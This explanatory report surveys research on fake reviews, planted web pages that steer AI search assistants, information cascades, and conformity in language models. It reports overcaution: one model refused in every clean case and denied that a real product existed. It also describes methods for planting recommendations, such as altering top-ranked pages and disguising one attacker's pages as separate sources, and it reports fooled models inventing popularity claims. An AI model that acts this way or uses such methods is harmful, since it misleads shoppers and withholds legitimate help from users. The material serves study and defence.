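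### Planted recommendations on the web

An assistant that searches the web before answering often finds no popularity count. Instead, it finds a forum thread, a blog post and a review that all praise the same product, and it may treat them as several people's opinions. Marketers have responded with generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI assistants will repeat it. Some of this is ordinary publicity, but in March 2026 China Central Television exposed operators who used fake reviews to get an invented brand into the top recommendations of Chinese assistants within hours.

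Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested planted recommendations without putting fake pages on the live web. Their benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 real products in 15 categories. For each product, the researchers ran a web search and saved ten of the resulting pages. On some pages they replaced the main brand name with an invented one and changed nothing else. They gave all ten pages to a model and asked for a recommendation, counting the attack as successful if the invented brand appeared in the answer.

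Altering the top three pages fooled the 12 models between 13.3% and 73.8% of the time. The invented brand took first place in 57% of the successful cases. A single altered page at the top of the results fooled the most vulnerable models 27% of the time, while the same page in any lower position worked 1% to 4% of the time. Outsiders can often reach the top position, because in more than half of the searches the top page came from a forum, blog or similar site where anyone with an account can post.

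The 27% and 73.8% figures are not directly comparable because the one-page test covered only six open models and only electronics and appliances, where models have good knowledge of the real brands. On those same products, three altered pages worked on the two most vulnerable models 58% and 64% of the time. Across all 12 models, three altered pages worked 23% of the time for phones and computers but 82% of the time for dining. People are especially likely to want recommendations for restaurants they have never heard of, and this is where models have the least knowledge to help them resist a fake.

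When models were fooled, they often invented evidence of popularity. Their answers contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases suggesting wide approval as answers in which the model wasn't fooled. When the researchers asked for a screen protector, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented brand with claims such as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese technology forum). The altered pages contained no such claim.

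Luo and Chen tested two small open models with reasoning switched on and off, and reasoning before answering raised the rate at which they were fooled by 18 percentage points for one and 9 for the other. But when models noticed the invented brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they were fooled. A little reasoning apparently helps a model justify what it has just read. Longer reasoning may help it catch the fake, or it may write more after it has already detected a problem.

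FORGE gives models the pages to work with, but in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), models run their own searches. The paper's framework, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answers every question once with clean search results and six times with different kinds of planted content, for a total of 308 cases per model. An attack succeeds if the model's answer recommends the attacker's product. The success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

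Text hidden in a web page rarely worked. Using three pages that separately praised the product and seemed to come from an institution, a news site and a forum succeeded 25% of the time on average. The most effective attack succeeded 37% of the time, using a review that cited an official-looking page and a forum post that cited both.

A follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash varied the number of planted pages. When the pages looked like separate sources, one page succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeated copies of one page did no better than a single copy, so the model discounted obvious repetition but not pages that one attacker had disguised as separate sources. Under Goldman's rule for agreeing experts, the second and third pages should have added no weight, because the attacker would have written them whether or not the product was good.

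Four models appear in both tests, and their results are strikingly different.

| Model | Fooled in FORGE, three altered pages | Attack success in SearchGEO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in FORGE and the most vulnerable in SearchGEO, probably in part because the two tests used different kinds of fakes. FORGE's altered pages are genuine web pages with one name changed, so their style doesn't reveal the change. SearchGEO's pages were written from scratch by a model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged them as possibly coordinated. FORGE also counts any appearance in a list of recommendations, and its questions are about everyday purchases. A company choosing a model for its shopping assistant could reach opposite conclusions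 about Gemini 3 Flash depending on which test it used.

Too much suspicion can also make an agent less useful. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend OpenClaw skills for high-stakes tasks such as payroll and trading. When three planted pages praised a skill that did not exist, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten. With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave sound answers in all ten cases, but Claude gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill existed. A good agent would have to do what neither model managed and look for evidence of a real product outside the pages praising it, such as a publisher with a history or other software that uses it.

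### How fake reviews affect people

People are vulnerable to the same tricks. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had 10,000 people in the United Kingdom shop on a site resembling Amazon. Each person chose one of five equally priced products, such as headphones or cordless vacuum cleaners, and had a chance of receiving it free. The consumer group Which? had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but the shoppers did not see these ratings.

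Inflating the bad product's star rating raised the share of people who chose it by 5.8 percentage points, an increase of 55%. Fake written reviews added about 6 points more, and they worked about as well when the reviewers admitted that the seller had paid them. To estimate how much shoppers lost, the researchers asked 1,000 other people, who had accurate information, what each product was worth to them. Fake stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Frequent online shoppers were affected more than others, despite their experience.

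Fake reviews can be hard to spot. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 people 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by a language model. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Seven leading models from early 2025 scored between 35.6% and 50% on the same reviews. They judged nearly every review real and caught only about 9% of the fakes.

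The test used only fifty reviews of household goods, and newer models may do better. The participants and models also saw each review without the reviewer's history, and the lockstep accounts on GitHub show how much such history can reveal. But a shopping agent that looks only at a review's wording has little evidence of whether it is fake, because a seller can always ask a model for more natural wording.

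### The cost-of-faking argument

If fakes are hard to recognise, a count's reliability depends on whether they are worth buying. For a seller of bad products, the calculation is:

profit from faking = extra profit from the higher count − cost of the fakes − (chance of punishment × penalty)

If sellers of bad products would lose money by buying fake downloads or reviews, they have no reason to buy them, so a high count remains some evidence of quality. Once fakes are profitable, these sellers can keep buying them until their products look as popular as good ones. A high count is then no longer evidence of quality, as in the earlier phone charger example.

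UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* describes a study of 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had solicited fake reviews on Facebook. The sellers' unit sales rose by 27.2% on average. Suppose a seller normally sells 500 bad kettles a month at $24 each, and keeps $8 per kettle after paying $12 to make it and $4 to the marketplace. If 100 fake reviews raise sales by 27.2% for three months, they bring in 408 extra sales, worth $3,264 to the seller.

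If anyone can post a review and a fake one costs $5, the 100 reviews cost $500. If the shop accepts reviews only from buyers, the seller also has to refund each fake reviewer's $24, gets only $20 of that back through the marketplace, and loses a kettle that cost $12 to make. With the $5 fee, each review then costs $21. If the shop also removes half of all fakes before they have any effect, the seller needs 200 to end up with 100.

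| Situation | Extra profit | Cost of fakes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can post a review | $3,264 | $500 | $2,764 gain |
| Only buyers can post | $3,264 | $2,100 | $1,164 gain |
| Only buyers can post, and the shop removes half the fakes | $3,264 | $4,200 | $936 loss |
| The same protections, but the fakes double sales | $12,000 | $4,200 | $7,800 gain |

In the ACES experiments, raising a product's rating by a tenth of a star increased GPT-4.1's chance of buying it from 10% to about 20%. If many customers use agents that respond this strongly, protections that used to make faking unprofitable may stop working. A signal therefore becomes less trustworthy as buyers rely on it more, unless faking it also becomes more expensive.

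ClawHub's count failed so completely because each false download cost almost nothing, while control of other people's computers can be worth a great deal. Planting web pages also takes little work. As Chen and colleagues point out, an attacker writes a few pages once, while a careful agent has to check its sources for every question. The same comparison of effort and reward applies to fake public comments on a proposed rule, where the reward is a favorable government decision.

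A count keeps some value even when faking is profitable, because some sellers are honest anyway. Knapp's *Fake reviews and naive consumers* models a market where some buyers don't know about fakes. In the model's only equilibrium, fake reviews blend in with real ones and still persuade people. Reviews can keep influencing buyers because they remain partly informative.

### Defences and their costs

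Meng and colleagues conclude that any review system without trustworthy purchase verification is open to mass-produced fakes. They did not test verification, and it is not a complete solution. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found that sellers of a wide range of products on Amazon had bought reviews through private Facebook groups. These reviews can pass verification because the shopper makes a real purchase and the seller refunds it. Verification makes fake reviews more expensive, as in the kettle example, but it also excludes people who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere. Free software has no purchase to verify, so a marketplace like ClawHub would need another check that is hard to fake, such as counting only downloads from accounts with a long history.

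Platforms can also remove fakes. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit revokes close to two million inauthentic votes a day and catches roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments. Reddit also said that users' exposure to spam was 20% lower in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget compares that quarter with the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) compares it with the same period a year earlier.

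These large numbers cover only what Reddit caught. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, found that TikTok removed fake activity from posts reported to it, while similar activity persisted on unreported posts. A marketer who plants content on Reddit for AI assistants to cite told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that her company keeps posting new material to replace whatever Reddit takes down. Some of her posts had appeared in ChatGPT's answers within a day, so removal has to be fast to be useful.

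Removal also burdens honest users. The volunteers who run Reddit's r/Biohackers forum restricted posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that they did this because vendors were planting posts for AI systems to find. Patients with sincere questions now have to use the weekly threads too.

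Shops have mixed motives for removing fakes, because they earn money on the sales that fakes bring in. In the model behind the UCLA article, quietly deleting fake reviews hurts a platform's revenue most in the short run. The most profitable policy is to convince the public that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to make this believable. A shop's assurance that its reviews are clean is therefore weak evidence unless outsiders can check it. Most of what is known about fake stars comes from GitHub's public activity records, and few other platforms publish anything similar.

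Consumer law can penalize fake reviews without costing platforms sales. In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission brought in a rule against buying and selling fake consumer reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. In the kettle example where only buyers can post, the seller gains $1,164, so a chance of just over 2% of paying one maximum penalty would wipe out the gain. If the fakes doubled sales, the chance would have to reach 15% even with removal. Investigators have to find the seller and collect the money, which is hard if the seller is abroad or trades under a new name every month. UCLA Anderson Review gives no measured effect of the rule and warns that regulation may not be enough if shoppers still distrust honest ratings.

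Another approach is to keep sellers from benefiting when a claim is repeated. *ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that processes reviews before a recommendation agent sees them. It extracts specific claims, such as "the battery lasts two days", and discards general praise. It then merges claims that mean the same thing, keeping positive and negative claims separate. The tool records only whether each claim appears, so five hundred reviews saying the battery lasts two days give the agent the same entry as one.

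The researchers tested ANTIDOTE by adding praise to the reviews of the product an agent had ranked last. With general praise in every review, the product rose only two places under the full system. Without the merging step, it rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with the open model Qwen3.5. Invented specific claims were harder to stop. Adding them to every review lifted the product 40 places with GPT-5.5 when there was no defence, and 14 places with ANTIDOTE. Adding them to a fifth of the reviews lifted it 13 places without the defence and still lifted it ten with it. ANTIDOTE lets even a single convincing false claim through because it does not check whether claims are true.

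Processing the reviews this way raised the text handled for each recommendation from about 87,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 150,000, and the time from 20 seconds to 23. More seriously, ANTIDOTE discards the number of honest buyers who report the same thing. If one buyer in 2,000 reports that a kettle leaks, it may be bad luck, but 200 such reports point to a fault. ANTIDOTE merges matching claims, so both kettles get the same entry. That suits a paid campaign, where the reviews copy one source, but is badly wrong for independent buyers. The tests showed no loss of recommendation quality from merging, but another language model judged that quality, and the tests did not look at how common a fault was. A compromise would be to merge only claims from accounts that seem connected, and to count the rest.

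Luo and Chen found similar trade-offs when they tried to protect models from planted pages. Accepting a brand only if it appeared on at least four of the ten pages blocked 90% of the fakes but discarded 63% of legitimate recommendations. An attacker who planted four pages instead of three could have passed the test. Moving forums and blogs below edited sites discarded no legitimate recommendations but removed only about a sixth of the fakes. A written warning to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands raised the average fooled rate by 10.5 percentage points, perhaps because it drew attention to the invented name. In SearchGEO, a more detailed warning about checking sources lowered the attacks' success rate for all three models that received it, in the best case from 17.4% to 6.1%.

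Warnings helped human shoppers too. In an experiment by Akesson and colleagues, a notice about fake reviews, which gave tips for spotting them but did not single out any product, reduced the financial harm by 44%. Suspicion is more harmful when people try to pick out particular reviews as fake. Participants in a study by Meng and colleagues identified 35.8% of the fakes but also called 34.2% of the real reviews fake. If 100 of a product's 1,000 reviews were fake and a shop deleted whatever such readers flagged, it would remove about 36 fakes and 308 genuine reviews, and the share of fakes among the rest would barely change.

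This mistrust already hurts honest sellers. In the Amazon research, fake reviews cut their unit sales by 4.4% on average, and they lowered their prices to compete. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025), the paper behind the UCLA article, finds that these lower prices largely make up for the harm mistrust does to consumers. The sellers get no such compensation. Shoppers in the research were especially wary of five-star ratings, although high ratings are a poor sign of manipulation, and they often turned to sponsored or expensive products, which are even worse guides to quality. They paid little attention to the number of reviews, one of the best signs that a rating is credible. An agent that penalizes every product with a near-perfect score would repeat the shoppers' mistake, and a seller could avoid the penalty by also buying a few four-star reviews.

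## Song recommendations that copy earlier recommendations

A popularity count can mislead even when every choice behind it is honest. If people see what others chose before choosing, a few early choices can decide all the later ones, and the total then looks as if thousands of people independently agreed. Economists have shown how this can happen even among people who reason well. Sociologists later observed a milder version among people choosing songs, and in 2026 researchers repeated the song experiment with language models.

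### How two choices can settle a thousand

Abhijit Banerjee developed the theory of information cascades, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch developed it independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). A person is in a cascade when their best choice is to follow earlier choices, regardless of their own information.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the simplest version. Suppose shoppers choose one at a time between a red kettle and a blue one, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each shopper examines both and forms a private impression, which is right 70% of the time. Shoppers can see what earlier shoppers bought, but not their impressions. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own impression.

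1. Asha goes first and has only her own impression, so her purchase reveals it.
2. Ben can work out what Asha thought. If he agrees with her, he buys the same kettle. If he disagrees, the two impressions cancel out and he goes by his own. Either way, his purchase also reveals his impression.
3. Suppose both bought the red kettle, but Chloe's impression favours the blue one. She has two impressions for red and one for blue, which leaves a 70% chance that red is better. She buys red.
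4. Dev knows that Chloe would have bought red whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position as she was, and he buys red too. So does everyone after him.

If Asha and Ben buy different kettles, their purchases cancel out and Chloe starts afresh, as Asha did.

For each pair of shoppers, there is a 49% chance that both are right, a 9% chance that both are wrong and a 42% chance that they split. A split restarts the process, so about 15.5% of cascades settle on the worse kettle (0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09)). On average, fewer than four people use their own impressions before a cascade begins.

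After a thousand sales, the red kettle might lead by 1,000 to 0, but the chance that it is the better one would still be 84.5%, the same as after two sales, because the effective number of opinions is still two. If the same thousand shoppers had judged separately, their majority would almost certainly have been right.

Everyone in the queue reasons correctly. Followers are right 84.5% of the time in the long run, compared with 70% if they had ignored everyone else. But later shoppers learn nothing from the choice of a shopper who copies. The outcome also depends on the order of arrival. If the first two shoppers prefer red and the next two prefer blue, everyone buys red, but everyone would buy blue if the same four people arrived in the opposite order.

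The 15.5% figure depends on how people break ties. In the 1992 paper, people with balanced evidence toss a coin, so Ben sometimes copies Asha against his own impression. His purchase then reveals less about his impression, and about 25% of cascades lead to the wrong choice. More options do not necessarily prevent this. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line and only one point gives a return, yet they can still settle on a wrong one.

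These cascades are also fragile. Suppose a magazine tests the kettles and prefers the blue one, though its test is only as reliable as one shopper's impression. The chance that red is better falls from 84.5% to 70%, and the next shopper who prefers blue will buy blue, even after a thousand sales of red. A shopping agent that finds a competent independent test should therefore not dismiss it just because a thousand buyers chose the other kettle.

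### Music Lab and the random upvote

Unlike the people in this queue, people in real crowds have different tastes and don't calculate odds. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested what happens when such people can see a count of others' choices. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

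One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. A second group also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another the eight worlds listed them from most to least downloaded.

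Showing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. It also made success harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Sorting the list by downloads strengthened both effects. The best songs seldom did very badly and the worst seldom did very well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Every download was genuine, yet someone who saw only one world's chart could not have told which hits owed their place to a lucky start.

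Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants false popularity counts that reversed the songs' true order. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order, and the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed both datasets in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that the crowds had largely corrected their early mistakes and were still correcting them when the experiments ended. A worse song can stay ahead until an experiment ends even while its lead shrinks.

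His explanation implies that a worse option stays ahead only if the share of people who choose it next is at least as large as the share who chose it before. Suppose 15% of people would choose a song over its rival on their own, but by accident 95% of the early choices went to it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and to earlier choices, about 55% of them choose it, which is less than the 95% needed to sustain its lead. Once its overall share has fallen to 75%, only about 45% of the next newcomers choose it, and the lead keeps shrinking.

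People seem to copy less than that. Van de Rijt also looked at laboratory experiments that closely resembled the kettle queue and found that participants gave earlier choices too little weight for a bad decision to spread. In his own longer experiment, the better option eventually took the lead in every trial. In the kettle model, relying too much on one's own impression is a mistake for the individual, but it keeps adding new information to the count.

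Users correct ratings less evenly on social media. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a news site where users vote comments up or down. A high score could reflect either a good comment or people copying one another, so they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Giving a new comment one upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to add another and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. When they gave a comment a downvote, later users corrected the rating.

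A comment that would have finished with 8 points finishes with about 10 if its first vote happens to be an upvote. An assistant that uses votes to choose which comments to summarise should treat scores of 8 and 10 as nearly the same. Taylor, one of the researchers, warned in his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), that high ratings need not mean high quality.

Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment in which Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone 93,019 new Reddit posts. A single vote had a large effect on a post's score four days later. An early upvote may give readers a better impression of a post and, because Reddit can rank posts by their votes, may also bring it more readers.

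### Music Lab with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. The models' training data might have included the original songs and signs of their popularity, so the researchers generated 48 new songs, each with a title and about 150 words of lyrics but no audio.

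Each agent received a short description of a person, including age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. It picked four songs from the 48 titles, then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one to others. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent began.

For each model, the researchers created 17 worlds that all started from zero:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts.
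- In eight counts-only worlds, 720 agents each saw the current counts beside the titles, which appeared in random order.
- In eight sorted worlds, 720 agents each saw the counts with the most recommended songs at the top.

A song's share of recommendations in the independent world measured its intrinsic appeal to that model. No song is objectively the best, so an agent that follows the count isn't necessarily wrong. The experiment shows whether the final count still reflects what the agents would have liked by themselves, which anyone using the count as evidence of preferences would need to know.

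**Divergence** measures how far songs' shares of recommendations in a world with counts differ from their shares in the independent world. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each song's two shares, then averages these across songs, giving more weight to songs that did well in the world with counts. If the shares match, divergence is zero. Suppose two songs would each get half the recommendations independently. A 60–40 split then gives a divergence of about 0.02, and a 79–21 split gives about 0.18, nine times as much.

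**Unpredictability** is the average gap in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and songs, taken over every pair of such worlds and all 48 songs.

When songs were listed in random order with their counts, the models' average divergence was about nine times that of people in the original Music Lab. When songs were also sorted by count, it was about four times the human figure. Sorting raised the models' divergence by 65%, but the ratio fell because sorting raised people's divergence by a larger proportion. People tend to pick from the top of a list even when its order is random, while most of the models showed little such preference. Position may therefore explain some of the human response to a sorted list, and the counts themselves may affect people less than the fourfold comparison implies.

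In the sorted worlds, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1%. In the independent condition, two groups of the same size differed by less than 0.3 points. The agents' own tastes were thus very stable, and showing the counts made the same model produce quite different hits from one world to another.

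Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better than the others, which diverged 2.4 times as far in the counts-only worlds and 3.2 times as far in the sorted ones. In the sorted worlds, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability also tended to diverge less. All 13 models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may well copy less.

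The researchers also checked whether a song's later success followed its intrinsic appeal or the choices of the first 30 agents. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| | Appeal and popularity, counts only | Appeal and popularity, sorted | First 30 and later choices, counts only | First 30 and later choices, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
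| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

A high correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and the later results doesn't prove copying, because early and late agents running on one model would often like the same songs anyway. GPT-5's figures fit this explanation fairly well, but Gemma 3 4B's don't. In Gemma's sorted worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later results almost perfectly, and the songs' intrinsic appeal hardly mattered. The remaining 690 agents in each world added almost no information about the songs to the count.

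To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched that ranking better in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts alone, and from 0.58 to 0.66 with sorting. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, with an average change near zero in the sorted worlds. Longer runs might still have shown self-correction. A change near zero is less worrying for a model like GPT-5, whose popularity rankings were already close to its independent ones, than for Gemma 3 4B.

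Part of the problem is that agents choose what to read before they judge it. A song with a low count gets fewer readers, and a song that nobody reads cannot gain recommendations, however good its lyrics are. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence in the sorted worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75. When they made the non-reasoning models' output less random, those models' average divergence rose slightly.

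The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study because there was no matched human group. The human figures come from the 2006 experiment, in which participants listened to different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and chose how many to try. Those differences could explain part of the "nine times" figure. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since every model had the same songs and instructions. Each population consisted of copies of one model. Nobody has yet run this experiment with mixed models or with people and agents together, though a real marketplace would have both.

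### Like counts in a simulated social network

Agents on a social network also have to decide whether to respond at all. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated a day on a network modelled on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to X. The 558 agents had profiles and connections based on those of real users, and all ran on the same small Qwen model. The simulation began with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. An active agent saw about 7 to 33 posts, each with its current number of likes and reshares, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

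Agents were much more likely to respond to posts that already had many responses. In the simplest condition, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's earlier engagement was associated with about 100 times the odds of a response. This does not show that the count caused the responses, because the researchers did not assign likes at random. A post that suited these agents would have attracted likes both early and late, even if no agent had looked at the number. Adding a like to randomly chosen posts, as Muchnik and colleagues did with upvotes, would separate the two explanations.

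In some runs, Peng and colleagues told the agents that people on the network typically repost. With long feeds, these agents responded less than others to unpopular posts, but their responses rose much more steeply with popularity. A single statement about what is normal can apparently change how closely agents' behaviour follows a popularity count. The result comes from one model and one topic, so other agents may react differently.

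### What a system needs to know about earlier choices

To discount a count correctly, a system must first determine when the count became visible. Suppose the red kettle leads the blue one by 994 sales to 6, and shoppers behave as they do in the cascade model. Very different histories could have produced those same totals.

| When shoppers could see earlier sales | Evidence behind the lead | Chance that red is better |
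|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 separate impressions | Practically 100% |
| After the first 20 sales | 20 separate impressions, split 14 to 6 | 99.9% |
| From the first sale | A lead of two impressions | 84.5% |

A shop can create the middle case by hiding sales figures at first. If it hides them for the first 20 sales, the chance that the crowd settles on the worse kettle falls from 15.5% to about 2%. The first 20 shoppers lose some useful guidance, but the expected number of shoppers who buy the worse kettle falls from about 155 in a thousand to about 28.

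If people could see the count throughout, the order of their choices can help in judging how much weight each choice deserves. Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey describes a model in which some people have better information than others. Someone who goes against a visible majority is then likely to be one of the better informed, so a late dissenting choice can deserve more weight than another vote for the leader. A total of 994 to 6 does not show whether the six bought before or after a majority formed.

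A system also needs to know how many people considered each option and turned it down, which sales and download figures leave out. The survey cites a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see only how many others have adopted something and don't know how many decided before them. In a large population, a cascade of adoption is then almost certain whether the product is good or bad, so a high count is no evidence of quality.

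An option's position on the page matters for a similar reason. Suppose 600 agents read a song at the top of the list and 300 recommend it, while 20 read a song near the bottom and 18 recommend it. The top song gets far more recommendations, but from only half its readers, compared with 90% of the other song's readers. Comparing these rates is much fairer than comparing totals, though still imperfect, because the readers could see the counts and may have picked songs they expected to like.

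How much to discount a popularity signal also depends on who made the choices. In Music Lab, people's later downloads matched the songs' appeal better than their earlier ones, so people's recent choices may deserve extra weight. For agents like those running on Gemma 3 4B, nearly all choices after the first 30 repeated earlier ones.

A system can also give popularity too little weight. The survey describes a model by Bohren in which some people copy and others judge alone, and observers have to guess how common copying is. If they greatly underestimate it, they can become certain of the wrong answer as copies accumulate. Observers who greatly overestimate it never settle on an answer, because a few dissenters can always change the observers' minds. A system that cannot find out how a popularity count arose should therefore let it break a near tie, but should not become much more confident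 each time the count doubles.

Agents that add to a count can make it more useful for the next reader. In the kettle queue, the problem arises because shoppers' purchases are public but their impressions are private. If every shopper also posted the impression they formed before looking at the sales, later shoppers would eventually be almost certain which kettle was better. An agent could do the same by recording its assessment of a product before it looks at the rating, and publishing that assessment even if it then buys the more popular product.

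## How models answer when every peer gives the same answer

To count mistakes, which they couldn't do with songs, researchers use questions with a known answer. They tell a model that several peers all gave the same answer, then check whether the model changes its own answer to match. Psychologists call this conformity, and they studied it in people long before anyone tested software for it.

### From Asch to BenchForm

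The method comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who described his experiments in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). A volunteer joined a group of actors and had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On most of the 18 rounds, the actors all named the same wrong line before the volunteer spoke. The right line was easy to see, so a volunteer who named the wrong one had probably followed the group.

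In Asch's conformity experiment, volunteers gave the group's wrong answer about 32% of the time, and 76% of them did so at least once, according to Macmillan's *Asch’s Conformity Experiment*. Three actors giving the wrong answer were enough for the full effect, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains, and even volunteers who never yielded often justified their disagreement without being asked. When a single actor gave the right answer, the 32% rate fell to 5.5%.

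People may follow a group to avoid standing out, which psychologists call normative influence, or because they take its answers as evidence, which is informational influence. A language model has no obvious reason to fear embarrassment, so informational influence seems more likely for models.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted Asch's design to language models. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require reasoning. Each of 11 models answered alone, then again after six scripted agents had answered. When all six agents were wrong, GPT-4o missed 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The rate was 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B and 95.3% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B.

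Two other versions gave the agents a history. In one, they answered five earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer, which raised GPT-4o's figure to 37.9%. In the other, they got the earlier questions wrong but all gave the right answer to the last one, and Llama 3.1 405B still missed 43.2% of the questions it could answer alone.

Some distrust is sensible in that last case. Suppose a question has four options and a model starts with no information about the agents' accuracy. After the agents give five wrong answers in a row, the model should estimate that they are right about one time in seven. That is worse than guessing, so an option's odds should halve when the agents choose it. But if the model gave its own answer a 90% probability and the agents then chose the same one, it should still give that answer 82% and keep it.

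### A larger test on 23 open models

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026), Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used three question sets. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, GPQA has 427 hard science questions, and SimpleQA has 4,326 factual questions that models answer in their own words.

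Each model first answered every question alone. It was then given the question again, along with answers that the researchers had written and attributed to other AI assistants. This second prompt did not include the model's first answer. The table shows how often models switched from a right answer to the wrong one attributed to the assistants.

| What the other assistants said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
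|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three gave the same wrong answer, one gave the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four did so and said they were absolutely certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four did so and added a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Going from one wrong assistant to four doubled the rate at which models abandoned a right answer on MMLU. Replacing one of the four with an assistant that gave the right answer lowered the rate by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. But models were hardly more likely to keep their right answer when the fourth assistant gave a different wrong one, so the improvement apparently came mostly from support for the right answer rather than from breaking the group's unanimity.

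Claims of certainty made at least 21 of the 23 models less likely to switch on each set of questions. Giving a reason made models slightly more likely to switch on average, but the effect varied by model. The only reason given was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation," so real arguments might persuade models more.

Some of the right answers that models gave up were lucky guesses. The models averaged 36.9% on GPQA. If they knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.369, so *k* is about 16%, and 57% of their right answers would be guesses. A model loses little knowledge by dropping a guess when four others agree on a different answer.

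To reduce the effect of guessing, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at correct answers that models had kept when one assistant contradicted them. When four assistants contradicted them, the models still changed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Guessing therefore explains only part of the result.

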